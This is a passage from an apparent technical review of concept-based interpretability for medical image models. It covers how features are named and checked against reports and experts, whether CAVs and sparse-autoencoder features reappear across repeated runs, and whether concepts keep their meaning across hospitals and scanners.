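Wesp and colleagues tested names more systematically. MedGemma first described a feature from five images and their metadata (such as the type of scan). In a separate call, it received the same images with five descriptions, one written for that feature and four for other features, and ranked them by fit. Guessing would give the true description a mean rank of 3 and put it first 20 times out of 100. For DINOv3, the mean rank was 1.26, and 83 of 100 descriptions ranked first. For BiomedParse, the mean rank was 1.48, and 70 ranked first.

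These results show that the descriptions are related to the images, but the test was easy. It covered only the 100 features with the best organ scores, out of thousands. The wrong descriptions came from randomly chosen features, so the judge could choose a rough description such as "CT of the abdomen" over descriptions of heads and knees. The judge also saw the same images that the description came from, so the test doesn't show whether the description predicts anything about new images.

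Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, used a harder test. They gave the judge a feature's name and up to 200 new images, half of which activated the feature, and asked whether the name applied to each image. They then compared the answers with the actual activations to calculate an F1 score, where random guessing gives 50%. On microscope images of tissue, the best way of choosing and presenting examples to the naming model reached about 70%. The names helped predict when a feature was active, but a pathologist who relied on them would often be wrong.

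The experiments also support a common objection to automated naming, that the images that activate a feature most strongly give a distorted picture of it. One feature in the tissue images represented unusually pale staining, but its strongest activations came from empty slides, which are pale but contain no tissue. When the naming model saw only the strongest examples, the F1 on tissue was 63.6%. It rose to 69.9% when the examples came from all active images except the weakest 40%. Satellite images showed the same pattern. On computer-generated faces, which contain few such outliers, strong examples worked well. The remedy is to name a feature from examples across its range and to test the name on images the naming model has not seen. This matters most for real medical images.

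Contrasting examples are harder to get right. Meissen and colleagues generated pairs of images that differed only in the concept. These pairs improved the names given to concepts in faces, where a hat or a pair of glasses is easy to remove. On tissue images, they lowered the F1 to 60.5%, compared with 68.4% for randomly chosen contrasting images. It isn't clear what the opposite of densely packed cells should look like. A chest drain is more like a pair of glasses than a tissue type, so generated pairs may work better for drains than for many diseases.

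An AI judge may also share the errors of the model that chose the name. If MedGemma tends to overlook drains, it may name a drain feature "pneumothorax" and then, as the judge, prefer that name. Wesp and colleagues reply that naming and judging were separate calls with different instructions, so the judge was not recognising its own words. This answers the concern about self-recognition, but both calls still use a model with the same weaknesses.

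This problem is more serious in the main comparison in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, which found more mammography concepts in a model trained on mammograms than in a general one. The comparison used each model's own encoders to name its neurons. If a general model can't connect an image with the word "calcification", few of its neurons would get such names, regardless of what they respond to.

The best evidence for AI judges comes from a test in which the right answer is known. Meissen and colleagues trained linear probes for labelled attributes of the generated faces and had their system name the resulting directions as if they were unknown. The generated names scored 85.2%, close to the 88.2% that the true labels scored under the same judge. The true labels fell short of 100% because the directions themselves are imperfect. This is good evidence that the judge works for faces, but a judge for medical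 images would need the same test with medical attributes, including ones it is likely to overlook.

### Checking names against radiology reports

Hospitals already have a human description of most scans in the form of the radiologist's report. Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *MEDCONCEPT*, used reports to check features of Merlin, a vision-language model for three-dimensional CT scans. They trained an SAE on Merlin's activations and gave each feature the medical term whose text vector lay closest to its direction. For a given patient, the names of the active features then form a list of predicted concepts. MedGemma reads the patient's report and marks each concept on the list as Aligned (the report supports it), Unaligned (the report contradicts or does not support it) or Uncertain. Each of the three scores is a share of the list:

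Aligned = number of concepts marked Aligned / number of concepts on the list

and likewise for the other two. If a patient has 25 concepts, of which the report supports 8, fails to support 15 and leaves 2 unclear, the scores are 0.32, 0.60 and 0.08.

The median Aligned score for the 25 strongest concepts was about 0.30 to 0.35 on Merlin Plus, a set of 25,494 abdominal scans. On AbdomenAtlas 3.0, which has 9,262 scans, the median Aligned score was below 0.1 and the median Unaligned score was above 0.8. Taken at face value, these scores mean that most of the concepts were wrong on Merlin Plus and nearly all were wrong on AbdomenAtlas 3.0.

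A correct concept counts as Unaligned if the radiologist didn't write it down, and radiologists often leave out normal or minor findings because they focus on what matters for the patient. Haque and colleagues think that differences in how detailed the reports are explain at least part of the gap between the datasets. They also trained a separate SAE for each dataset, so the features themselves may differ in quality. An Unaligned mark can mean that the feature has the wrong name, that it fired by mistake, or that the report is incomplete, and the score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

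Features can also be marked as aligned too easily. A feature named "liver" would agree with almost any report on an abdominal scan, whatever the feature responds to. Repeating the analysis with the names shuffled among the features would show how much agreement comes from such general terms, but Haque and colleagues do not report this control. They did find that the scores hardly changed when they varied the randomness of MedGemma's answers, which shows that the measurement is repeatable but not that it is correct. Reports seem most useful for choosing which names a clinician should look at first.

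### Asking specialists and other people

In *CytoSAE*, Dasdelen, Lim and colleagues trained an SAE with 49,152 features on the activations of a model for images of blood cells. An expert with about 15 years of experience in diagnosing disease from the appearance of cells then reviewed 50 features. The researchers sampled these at random from the strongly active ones, which is better than picking attractive examples. The expert named, for instance, a feature for eosinophils (a type of white blood cell) with large granules. The paper reports only that the features captured various relevant properties of cells, and does not give the number that failed.

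Dasdelen and colleagues also compared two genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia, selecting the 50 features most over-represented in each subtype's patients. Experts judged whether each feature showed something a specialist would recognise as specific to that subtype. They accepted 32 of 50 for CBFB::MYH11 but only 10 of 50 for PML::RARA. A feature can therefore separate groups of patients without showing anything an expert recognises as specific to one group. The 40 rejected PML::RARA features may reflect chance differences between small groups of patients, the way a laboratory stained its slides, or real signs of the disease that nobody has described.

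An expert who reviews a set of images also has to decide how much the images can vary and still show one concept. Müller (2025) studied this in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, with 33 lay people and a simulated AI system that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. For each decision, participants saw five image snippets that supposedly showed the concept the system had recognised, and rated the system from 0 to 100. The examples below are for a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, and the ratings are averages over all situations in the experiment.

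| Type of concept | What the snippets showed | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | people walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalised | people doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | people standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation to the tracks | people walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | people with similar clothing | 31.9 |

Müller expected participants to rate the generalised concepts as highly as the precise ones, because being on the tracks is dangerous whatever a person is doing there. Instead, participants rated the generalised concepts lower, and no differently from concepts that consistently showed the wrong action. They were much better at noticing a wrong relation to the tracks than a wrong action. In their comments, they often complained that the snippets were too varied.

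A feature that responds to chest drains of every type and in every position is more useful than one that responds to a single type. But its images are also more varied, so it might get a lower rating in any study that asks people how coherent a concept looks. Radiologists may be less easily misled than the lay participants, who had no training in railway safety and saw no real AI system. Müller notes that train drivers pay more attention to what people are doing than these participants did.

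Clinicians' ratings of their own understanding can be too high. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of the 33 that explicitly measured understanding, 25 reported a benefit, typically based on ratings. But one of the better studies tested 27 ophthalmologists' understanding and found that they often overestimated it. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias.

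Only six of the studies evaluated concepts, with mostly encouraging results. The largest involved 46 clinicians at six hospitals, who found concept-based explanations of fetal ultrasound scans useful in about three-quarters of cases. Three studies of prostate MRI allow a comparison between types of explanation, because all three tested them with radiologists. In one, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly for understanding, trust and usefulness, mainly because the heatmaps marked the wrong places. In a companion study, also with ten radiologists, heatmaps did not help them detect lesions. In the third, seven radiologists used interactive concept-based explanations, and their understanding, trust and accuracy in scoring lesions all improved.

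The studies of concepts and heatmaps differed in more than the type of explanation, and nobody randomly assigned the same radiologists' cases to one type or the other, so the results don't establish that concepts work better. An explanation that people understand can also do harm. In a study with six clinicians, which Ud Din and colleagues also include, scores for named attributes and typical example images raised confidence in the model's predictions, both correct and wrong.

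Ratings and gains in accuracy are indirect measures of interpretability. A more direct test would be to show clinicians images that activate a feature and images that do not, then ask them to sort new images into the two groups. Their accuracy would show whether they can recognise new instances, and comparing their descriptions of the feature would show whether they agree on what it stands for. The medical SAE studies by Wesp et al., Haque et al. and Dasdelen et al. did not include such a test, although Wesp et al. call evaluation by experts a key next step.

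### Does a concept need a name that medicine already has?

Tests based on labels, fixed vocabularies or reports can only confirm concepts that people already have words for. A feature that fails such a test may be meaningless, or it may show something real that the test has no word for. In *Glyph*, radiologists recognised swollen loops of bowel in a feature that an automated method could not interpret. This is a mild case because medicine has words for such loops. It is harder to decide what to do with a pattern that nobody has a word for.

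A clinician can't look up an unnamed pattern in a textbook. Holmberg and colleagues' account suggests that coining a name helps only if people can learn to recognise the pattern from examples, as children learn most of their concepts. Evidence that people can do this comes from chess. AlphaZero is a program that taught itself chess and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero might have and human players might lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task, contains no irrelevant information and can be passed from one player to another.

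To find candidates, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred in a position with continuations it had considered and rejected. They looked for a direction v in its activations that scores higher along the preferred line at every step t:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺_t ≥ v·z⁻_t for all t

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and the rejected lines, and keeping the sum of the absolute weights ‖v‖₁ small removes information the concept does not need. (For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed.)

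Schut and colleagues tested whether each candidate concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions typical of the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A concept counted as teachable if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the rest because the concepts' directions were no easier to build from activations in AlphaZero's own games than from activations in human games, which suggested that the concepts weren't new.

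Finally, four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve positions based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in examples, and took a further test. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before. The concepts were interpretable in the sense that the grandmasters could learn from examples to recognise new instances, even though none of the concepts had an established name.

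The study is small, and its participants are exceptionally good at learning chess patterns, so it shows that such learning is possible but not how common it is. Still, it is a strong argument against requiring a concept to have a medical name in advance. A reasonable rule would be that a candidate concept is interpretable if clinicians can learn to recognise it in new images and agree on a description, even if they have to invent a term.

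In medicine, unlike in chess, nobody can assume that the model is better than human experts. AlphaZero's results show that its way of playing is worth learning, whereas a pattern in a pneumothorax classifier may be a shortcut. With enough examples, radiologists could perhaps learn to see the faint texture that a portable X-ray machine leaves on an image. The texture would then be an interpretable concept that they could name, but they would also be able to tell that it comes from the machine and is not a sign of a collapsed lung.

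## Does the same concept come back when the analysis is repeated?

An analyst who finds a direction for chest drains in a pneumothorax classifier has often run the analysis only once. If a colleague repeats it on the same classifier and gets a clearly different direction, the first result depended on details of the analysis that have nothing to do with drains. Refit stability is the part of semantic stability that concerns such repetitions. It leaves aside whether the meaning survives a change of images, for instance at another hospital. Four things can differ between two analyses:

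- The random seed sets the starting weights of a probe or an SAE, and often the order of its training data.
- The negative examples are the images without the concept that help to define a CAV.
- The probing data are the whole collection of images from which the analyst records activations.
- The training run produces the model itself, so a new run gives the analyst a different network to explain.

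### Fitting the same CAV again

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, made an early attempt to measure this for CAVs. They trained each CAV 15 times from different starting conditions and multiplied two averages:

retrieval stability = mean F1 × mean cosine similarity

The F1 score measures how well a CAV separates its concept from other concepts on held-out images. Cosine similarity measures how closely the 15 CAVs match in direction. It is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

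Agreement between runs would be a poor test on its own. In the deepest layer examined in ResNet, an image classifier, one type of concept activation vector (CAV) pointed in nearly the same direction every time (mean cosine similarity 0.976) but separated the concept poorly (F1 0.423).

The number of weights in a CAV made a large difference to its stability. A layer in an image network has many channels, each producing a grid of values, and a full CAV has one weight for every channel at every position. In the first layer that Mikriukov and colleagues tested in YOLO5, an object detector, full CAVs had a stability of 0.199. Averaging the activations over all positions, which leaves one weight per channel, raised it to 0.732. Averaging over channels, which leaves one weight per position, raised it only to 0.223, so the information about the concept was mainly in the channels. The researchers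 recommend at least 40 to 60 examples per concept, since 80 were usually only slightly better. Their examples for the object detectors were cut-out heads, torsos and legs on a background of random noise, and real X-rays may need more.

They also tested attribution stability, which is how steady the estimated effect of a concept on the output is. The estimate is the dot product of the CAV and the gradient, which lists how strongly the output responds to a small increase in each entry of the activation. They compared the ordinary gradient with the gradient averaged over 50 noisy copies of the same image, and checked how often the effect kept its sign and how much its size changed. The ordinary gradient was less stable in early layers, where they advise using the average.

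The choice of negative examples also causes variation. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) analysed the common case in which an analyst has a few labelled examples of a concept and draws the negatives at random from a large pool. They proved that the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of negatives, assuming that the CAV approaches a limiting direction as N grows and that a few other conditions hold. Experiments on images, tables, text and image–text models, with N between 10 and 300, agreed with this.

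The score that analysts usually report, Kim and colleagues' TCAV score, is less stable. It is the share of a class's images for which the estimated effect of the concept is positive. Suppose that in a class of 100 X-rays, the effect is clearly positive for 50, clearly negative for 30, and almost zero for 20, whose sign depends on the same tiny change in the CAV. If all 20 come out slightly positive in one run, the score is 0.70. If they come out slightly negative in the next, it is 0.50, which would mean that the concept has no consistent effect. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often stopped falling as N grew, and they attribute this mainly to such borderline images.

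Averaging the scores of s independent runs divides the variance by s. For a stable direction, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using as many negatives as possible and taking the difference between the mean activations of the two sets, which is also much faster than training a classifier. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend splitting the negatives among several runs and averaging the results. The average score is reproducible, but it does not show that the concept barely affects the borderline images.

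Drawing more negatives from the same pool can't correct for the choice of pool. Wenkmann and Garreau cite Ramaswamy and colleagues, who found that CAVs for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they come from different probing datasets. In a collection where nearly every chest drain appears with a pneumothorax, a drain CAV could converge closely on a direction that mixes the two. It would pass any test that draws new negatives from that collection, even though the label "drain" would be wrong.

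### Matching two dictionaries

The numbering of SAE features is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 3,407 in the next, or to nothing. To compare two runs, researchers compute the cosine similarity between every direction aᵢ in the first dictionary and every direction bⱼ in the second, and then look for the one-to-one pairing π with the highest average:

stability = max over π of (1/n) Σᵢ cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))

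Trying every pairing would take far too long for thousands of features, but a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently. Here are the similarities for two dictionaries with three features each:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| a₂ | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| a₃ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Feature a₁ clearly belongs with b₁. Pairing a₂ with b₂, its closest counterpart, leaves a₃ with b₃ and gives an average of (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.40)/3 = 0.65. Pairing a₂ with b₃ and a₃ with b₂ gives a slightly higher average of (0.95 + 0.55 + 0.50)/3 = 0.67, so this is the best one-to-one matching. Taking the highest value in each row instead gives (0.95 + 0.60 + 0.50)/3 = 0.68, but this overstates the agreement because a₂ and a₃ share the partner b₂ and b₃ has none.

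Researchers often count a feature as the same only if the similarity is at least 0.7. Only one of the three features met that standard, so an average of 0.67 does not mean that about two-thirds of the dictionary came back. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses a stricter criterion. The best matching of the encoders' weights and the best matching of the decoders' directions must pair a feature with the same partner, and both similarities must be above 0.7.

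The choice between one-to-one and free matching may matter less in large dictionaries than in the example. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both on SAEs with 16,384 features and got nearly identical sets of matched features.

Similar directions also need to have similar meanings. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, had a language model describe matched features from two runs and rate how alike the descriptions were, from 1 to 10. The mean rating was 8.28 for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 and 1.71 for pairs below about 0.11. Cosine similarity is therefore a reasonable proxy for shared meaning, but these ratings don't justify 0.7 as the cut-off, because the top group includes all pairs above 0.58.

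### How much of a dictionary comes back?

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) four times on the same activations of image models, changing only the random seed. For DINOv2, a general image model, features in TopK dictionaries from different runs had an average similarity of 0.54 under the best matching. In one comparison, the second most important feature for "rabbit" had no counterpart in the other run with a similarity above 0.58. Fel and colleagues take the average to mean, as a first approximation, that half of the concepts returned and half were new. But the average could be the same if every feature returned in a distorted form, and only by looking at the distribution of similarities can we distinguish the two cases.

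Song and colleagues report a more encouraging result, an average agreement of 0.80 between runs for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They had chosen the settings that gave the highest agreement for each type of SAE, so this figure is closer to what careful tuning can achieve than to what an analyst would get by default. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) examines a small model of patients' clinical histories and reports that only 21% of features recurred across three seeds at a threshold of 0.7. It warns against treating individual features as robust biomarkers.

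Rare features are the least stable. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the average similarity was 0.96 for the most frequently active features and 0.51 for the rarest. This is a problem for medicine, where an uncommon finding can be the most important one on the image. If analysts discarded every feature that failed to recur, features for rare diseases would probably be among the first they lost. A CAV might be better for a rare finding that already has a name, if there are enough examples of it.

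More data can help SAEs find the same features again. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of activation data from a language model with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With 5 million tokens, 2% of the features matched the reference under the strict criterion, and with 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction came close to the reference with much less data. Automated interpretability scores did not rise consistently with more data, and some smaller runs scored higher than the reference. So neither a low loss nor convincing descriptions show that another run would find the same features.

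The size of the dictionary also affects how well runs agree. Song and colleagues built artificial data from 80 known directions and trained SAEs with 160 features on them. The learned features matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. An SAE with more features than there are true directions can represent one direction by several slightly different features, and each run learns a different selection. Two runs can therefore disagree even when each dictionary is accurate.

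In theory, an SAE could have a unique solution. Suppose every activation lies on one of two lines and the SAE may use only one feature at a time. Only features along those two lines can rebuild all the activations exactly, so every successful run must find them. If the activations fill the wedge between the lines and the SAE may use two features at a time, any pair of directions that encloses the wedge can rebuild them exactly. Song and colleagues cite a general theorem that the dictionary of features is unique, apart from the features' order and scale, if each activation is an exact sum of at most K features, no other combination of K features gives the same sum, and the data are varied enough. Real SAEs never reconstruct activations exactly, so the theorem explains why stability is possible but does not guarantee it.

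### Tying the dictionary to the data

An ordinary SAE can place its dictionary directions anywhere, including where no image's activation lies. Fel and colleagues restrict them to the convex hull of the data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the activations, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. If the activations are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), then (2, 1) is allowed because it is halfway between the first and the last, but (3, −1) is not, because no such average produces it.

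Using hundreds of millions of activations in every training step would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first reduce them to 32,000 cluster centres C. The dictionary is then

D = WC + Λ

where each row of W contains the weights for one entry and Λ is a small correction of limited size. Without Λ, the method is called an Archetypal SAE, and with it, a relaxed Archetypal SAE. The correction is necessary because cluster centres lie inside the cloud of activations and miss its extremes. On DINOv2, the relaxed version was far more stable than the TopK SAE and reconstructed the activations almost as well:

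| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Similarity of the two closest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.838 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.728 |
| Convex matrix factorisation, an older method | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.999 |
| Relaxed Archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.973 |

The last column shows one of the drawbacks. At least two entries in the relaxed Archetypal dictionary were nearly duplicates, and other measures suggest that its entries share a few dominant directions. About 2% of the entries were never active. Similar entries also make a high matching score easier to reach, so the measure may account for part of the gain in stability. The published code also starts W from the same fixed values in every run, so runs that share cluster centres begin with the same dictionary, which may explain some of their agreement. Fel and colleagues derive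 a mathematical limit on how much two such dictionaries can differ, but the limit is large even when the data are identical, so the support for the method comes from the experiments.

One of those experiments is good evidence that the gain is real. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as different gems, and checked whether single features could indicate which objects were present. On DINOv2, relaxed Archetypal SAEs were 94.5% accurate and TopK SAEs 81.4%. But the dictionary had exactly as many entries as there were kinds of object, and nobody knows the right number for a chest X-ray model. The method may also not transfer easily to other kinds of data, since Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from it on a language model.

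A more successful approach was to train several sparse autoencoders (SAEs), pool their features, remove duplicates and initialize a new SAE with the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable features, though the extra training runs required more computation.

### Is a single feature the right unit?

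Gerasimov and colleagues ran the largest of these repetition tests, training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2 with the same data in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the runs, as about 52% did, and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%, as about 10% did. Training for much longer reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

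The stable features were easier to interpret. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to predict which new passages would activate the feature. Perfect prediction scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features often concerned spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while descriptions of stable features more often concerned phrases or meanings. But a good description does not guarantee stability. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features still had high interpretability scores, although few recurred.

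These results support a strict rule that a feature is not a concept of the model if it disappears when the analysis is repeated, however convincing its name is. A radiologist could spend an hour working out what such a feature stands for, and a colleague who repeats the analysis with a different random seed could find no matching feature.

The usual reply is that the runs may describe the same thing with different axes. The position of a chest drain on an X-ray, for example, has two dimensions. One run might describe it by height and distance from the left edge, and another by two diagonals. Extend the earlier example, in which two runs rebuilt the activation (2, 1) from different pairs of directions, by a third unit, so that h = (2, 1, 5) and the first two units encode the position. One run's scores are still 2 and 1 and the other's 2.2 and 0.4, but the sum of their squares is the same:

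2² + 1² = 2.2² + 0.4² = 5

This sum measures how much of h lies in the plane that both pairs of directions span. The plane is the same in both runs, so it could be a better candidate concept than any single direction within it.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this mechanism can produce instability. They built artificial data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the directions lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 directions in nearly every run, but features for those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the space spanned by one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. A simple classifier trained to identify unstable directions in one run worked almost as well on another.

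However, the shared space in GPT-2 was much larger than a plane. Its effective dimension was about 60% of the layer's, compared with 80% for the stable features. A space that large cannot be given a useful name, and two spaces of that size will overlap considerably by chance. The shared space may contain smaller recurring subspaces, each with a clear meaning, but the experiment did not isolate them. Gerasimov and colleagues also note that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

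Unstable features also carry some information, although removing stable features did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues continued training an SAE built from highly reproducible features, some of its features drifted towards less reproducible directions. Since this training mainly rewards accurate reconstruction, those directions probably help with it. Results from SAEs with a sparsity penalty are consistent with this, as they had almost no unstable features but explained 83% of the variance, against 89% for TopK SAEs at similar sparsity.

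The strict rule therefore seems right for naming features but not for judging the underlying structure. An analyst should not name a single feature that only one run has found. A subspace that recurs is a legitimate candidate, but it must also be interpretable, which means that clinicians can say what its images have in common and what changes from one part of it to another. This is feasible for a plane but not for a subspace with hundreds of dimensions. Song and colleagues list measures of agreement between subspaces as future work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that researchers report stability across seeds and present SAE features as one valid decomposition, not as the model's true features.

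### Refitting the analysis or retraining the model

If an analyst fits ten SAEs to one pneumothorax classifier, the differences between them come from the analysis. When a developer trains the classifier ten times and the analyst examines each version, the networks themselves may differ. A concept can therefore appear in all ten SAEs fitted to one network and still be an accident of that network's training run, as may have happened with the heart-recording concepts that reversed direction after retraining.

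In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) argues that if people treat a model's output as a measurement, all models from equally acceptable ways of training should give about the same value for the same observation. She calls this measurement stability and points out that no test of a single trained model can establish it, which is a reason to repeat the training. In her example, two models estimated air temperature from different but overlapping sets of sensors. They had similar errors, were similarly well calibrated and were similarly robust to noise, yet the gap between their estimates varied systematically with the temperature. Some disagreement is less surprising here than between two runs of one design, because the models had different inputs. Still, the example shows that two models with similar accuracy may not measure the same thing.

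Her definition compares measurements rather than internal representations, which is also the practical way to compare concepts after retraining. The order of a network's units is arbitrary. If two classifiers are identical except that their two units are swapped, the drain direction is (1, 0) in one and (0, 1) in the other. The cosine similarity between these directions is 0, even though they give every X-ray the same drain score. Researchers should therefore compare scores on a shared set of X-rays instead of comparing directions.

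The test a concept has to pass depends on the claim. To explain the outputs of the one classifier a hospital has installed, the concept only needs to reappear in repeated analyses of that classifier. It needs to reappear across several training runs to support a claim that classifiers trained on ChestX-ray14 generally represent drains, or a plan to keep using the same concept names after the manufacturer retrains its software.

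## Does a concept keep its meaning across images, scanners and hospitals?

A direction can come back unchanged every time someone repeats the analysis and still mean different things at different hospitals. Suppose a direction in a chest X-ray model gives each image the score

s = effusion + 2 × portable

where "effusion" is 1 if there is fluid around the lung and 0 otherwise, and "portable" is 1 if the image comes from a portable X-ray machine and 0 otherwise. Hospital A uses only fixed machines. There, the score is 1 for every image with an effusion and 0 for the rest, so its radiologists have every reason to name the direction "pleural effusion". Hospital B also has portable machines. An image from one of these scores 2 even if there is no effusion, twice as much as an effusion on a fixed machine. The direction is identical at both hospitals, but at hospital B it mainly tracks the machine.

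Real models encode where an image comes from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) builds on an earlier finding that one model's activations for microscope images of tissue clustered by medical centre. The paper distinguishes biological features, which reflect the patient's condition, from confounding features, such as differences in staining and scanners. It defines robustness as insensitivity to confounding features. A candidate concept needs the same insensitivity for its name to stay accurate.

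### Entanglement, position and layer

The score s mixes two properties, which Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call entanglement. On their definition, the CAV v for one concept is entangled with a second concept if

a⁺·v > a⁻·v

for every activation a⁺ from an image with the second concept and every activation a⁻ from an image without it. A drain CAV is entangled with pneumothorax, for example, if every X-ray with a pneumothorax gets a higher drain score than every X-ray without one. Real images would hardly ever meet such a strict condition, so in practice they look at the cosine similarity between the CAVs of the two concepts.

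They tested this on artificial images, training one network on each of three versions that differed in how shapes, colours and textures occurred together. When every combination was equally likely, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept. The CAV for red also tended to point away from those for blue and green, because a shape can have only one colour, so it partly meant "not blue" and "not green".

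Entanglement can make a concept look important when it isn't. In the version where only triangles could be red, the TCAV scores suggested that red counted towards the class "striped triangles", although colour is irrelevant to that class. Nicolson and colleagues infer that the network probably did not use red, because it recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. This result shows that the network didn't need red to recognise them, but it could still have given red a little weight.

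A CAV can also depend on position, which means that it gives a higher score to images with the concept in one place than to images with the same concept elsewhere. In layers that produce a grid of values, the test is to compute the length of the CAV's weights, across all channels, at each position:

S(row, column) = ‖v(row, column, all channels)‖

In a grid with two positions and two channels, a drain CAV might have the weights (0.8, 0.6) on the left and (0, 0.1) on the right. These weight vectors have lengths 1 and 0.1, so a drain on the right of the image hardly affects the score. The weights depend on where the concept appears in the example images. When Nicolson and colleagues used examples with red shapes on only one side, the weights were concentrated on that side. A hospital whose example images mostly show drains on one side of the chest could get a CAV that misses drains on the other.

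The third property concerns layers. If f is the part of the network between two layers, the CAVs v₁ and v₂ are consistent when

f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

for every image, where a₁ and a₂ are the image's activations in the two layers. A single ReLU can make this impossible. Let f(a) = ReLU(a) and v₁ = 1. From a₁ = 1, adding v₁ raises the output from 1 to 2. From a₁ = −1, it leaves the output at 0. No single v₂ fits both cases. For smooth functions, Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistency requires f to be the sum of a linear part and a part that repeats itself at intervals of exactly v₁, which is unlikely in a trained network.

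Layers sometimes disagree even about whether a concept raises or lowers an output. In one network, the concept "cross" seemed to count towards the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in another, although probes decoded shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. Nicolson and colleagues measure this kind of disagreement with

layer agreement = |2 × (share of layers with a TCAV score above that of random CAVs − 0.5)|

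If three of four layers are above the random level, the agreement is 0.5. Agreement averaged 0.84 for the artificial images and 0.87 for a network trained on photographs, but 23% and 14% of the scores, respectively, were 0.5 or lower. This may be because CAVs in different layers capture different aspects of a concept, so an analyst should report the layer along with the concept's name.

Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, applied all three checks to a melanoma classifier. The clinical concepts came from photographs labelled by whether a skin feature, such as visible blood vessels, was regular, irregular or absent. With random photographs as negatives, the CAVs for these concepts were only 50–65% accurate, probably because many of the random photographs also contained the concept. With photographs labelled "absent" as negatives, accuracy rose to 60–75%.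 The TCAV scores also made medical sense, since irregular features counted towards a melanoma prediction.

The similarities between the CAVs undermined this result. The CAV for regular vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vessels, and of zero or less with every other clinical concept. Other opposite concepts were also often each other's closest match. Nicolson attributes this to the shared negatives, because the pattern disappeared with random negatives, and concludes that the TCAV scores for the clinical concepts are not interpretable. A similarity of 0.11 is small, and some similarity is reasonable because both CAVs separate visible vessels from absent ones. But it casts doubt on whether the CAV for regular vessels captures their regularity. To capture the difference between regular and irregular vessels, an analyst could use photographs of irregular vessels as the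 negatives.

The other two checks also found problems. Rulers in the photographs, a possible shortcut, were easy to decode. But the ruler CAV counted towards melanoma in one layer and against it in another. The accuracies of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point, so there was little reason to trust one layer over the other. The CAV for dark borders had most of its weight at the top of the image. Adding random flips to the training photographs improved its accuracy but barely changed where the weight was.

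### Dates and logos

Hospitals also differ in what they print on their images. A date or a logo doesn't change the patient's condition, so it shouldn't change the evidence for a concept. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four public datasets. The concepts were lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The concept scores came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answered a fixed prompt about the three concepts.

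For each photograph, they took four steps:

1. Divide the image into about seven regions.
2. Black out 50 different combinations of regions and record how much each concept's score changes.
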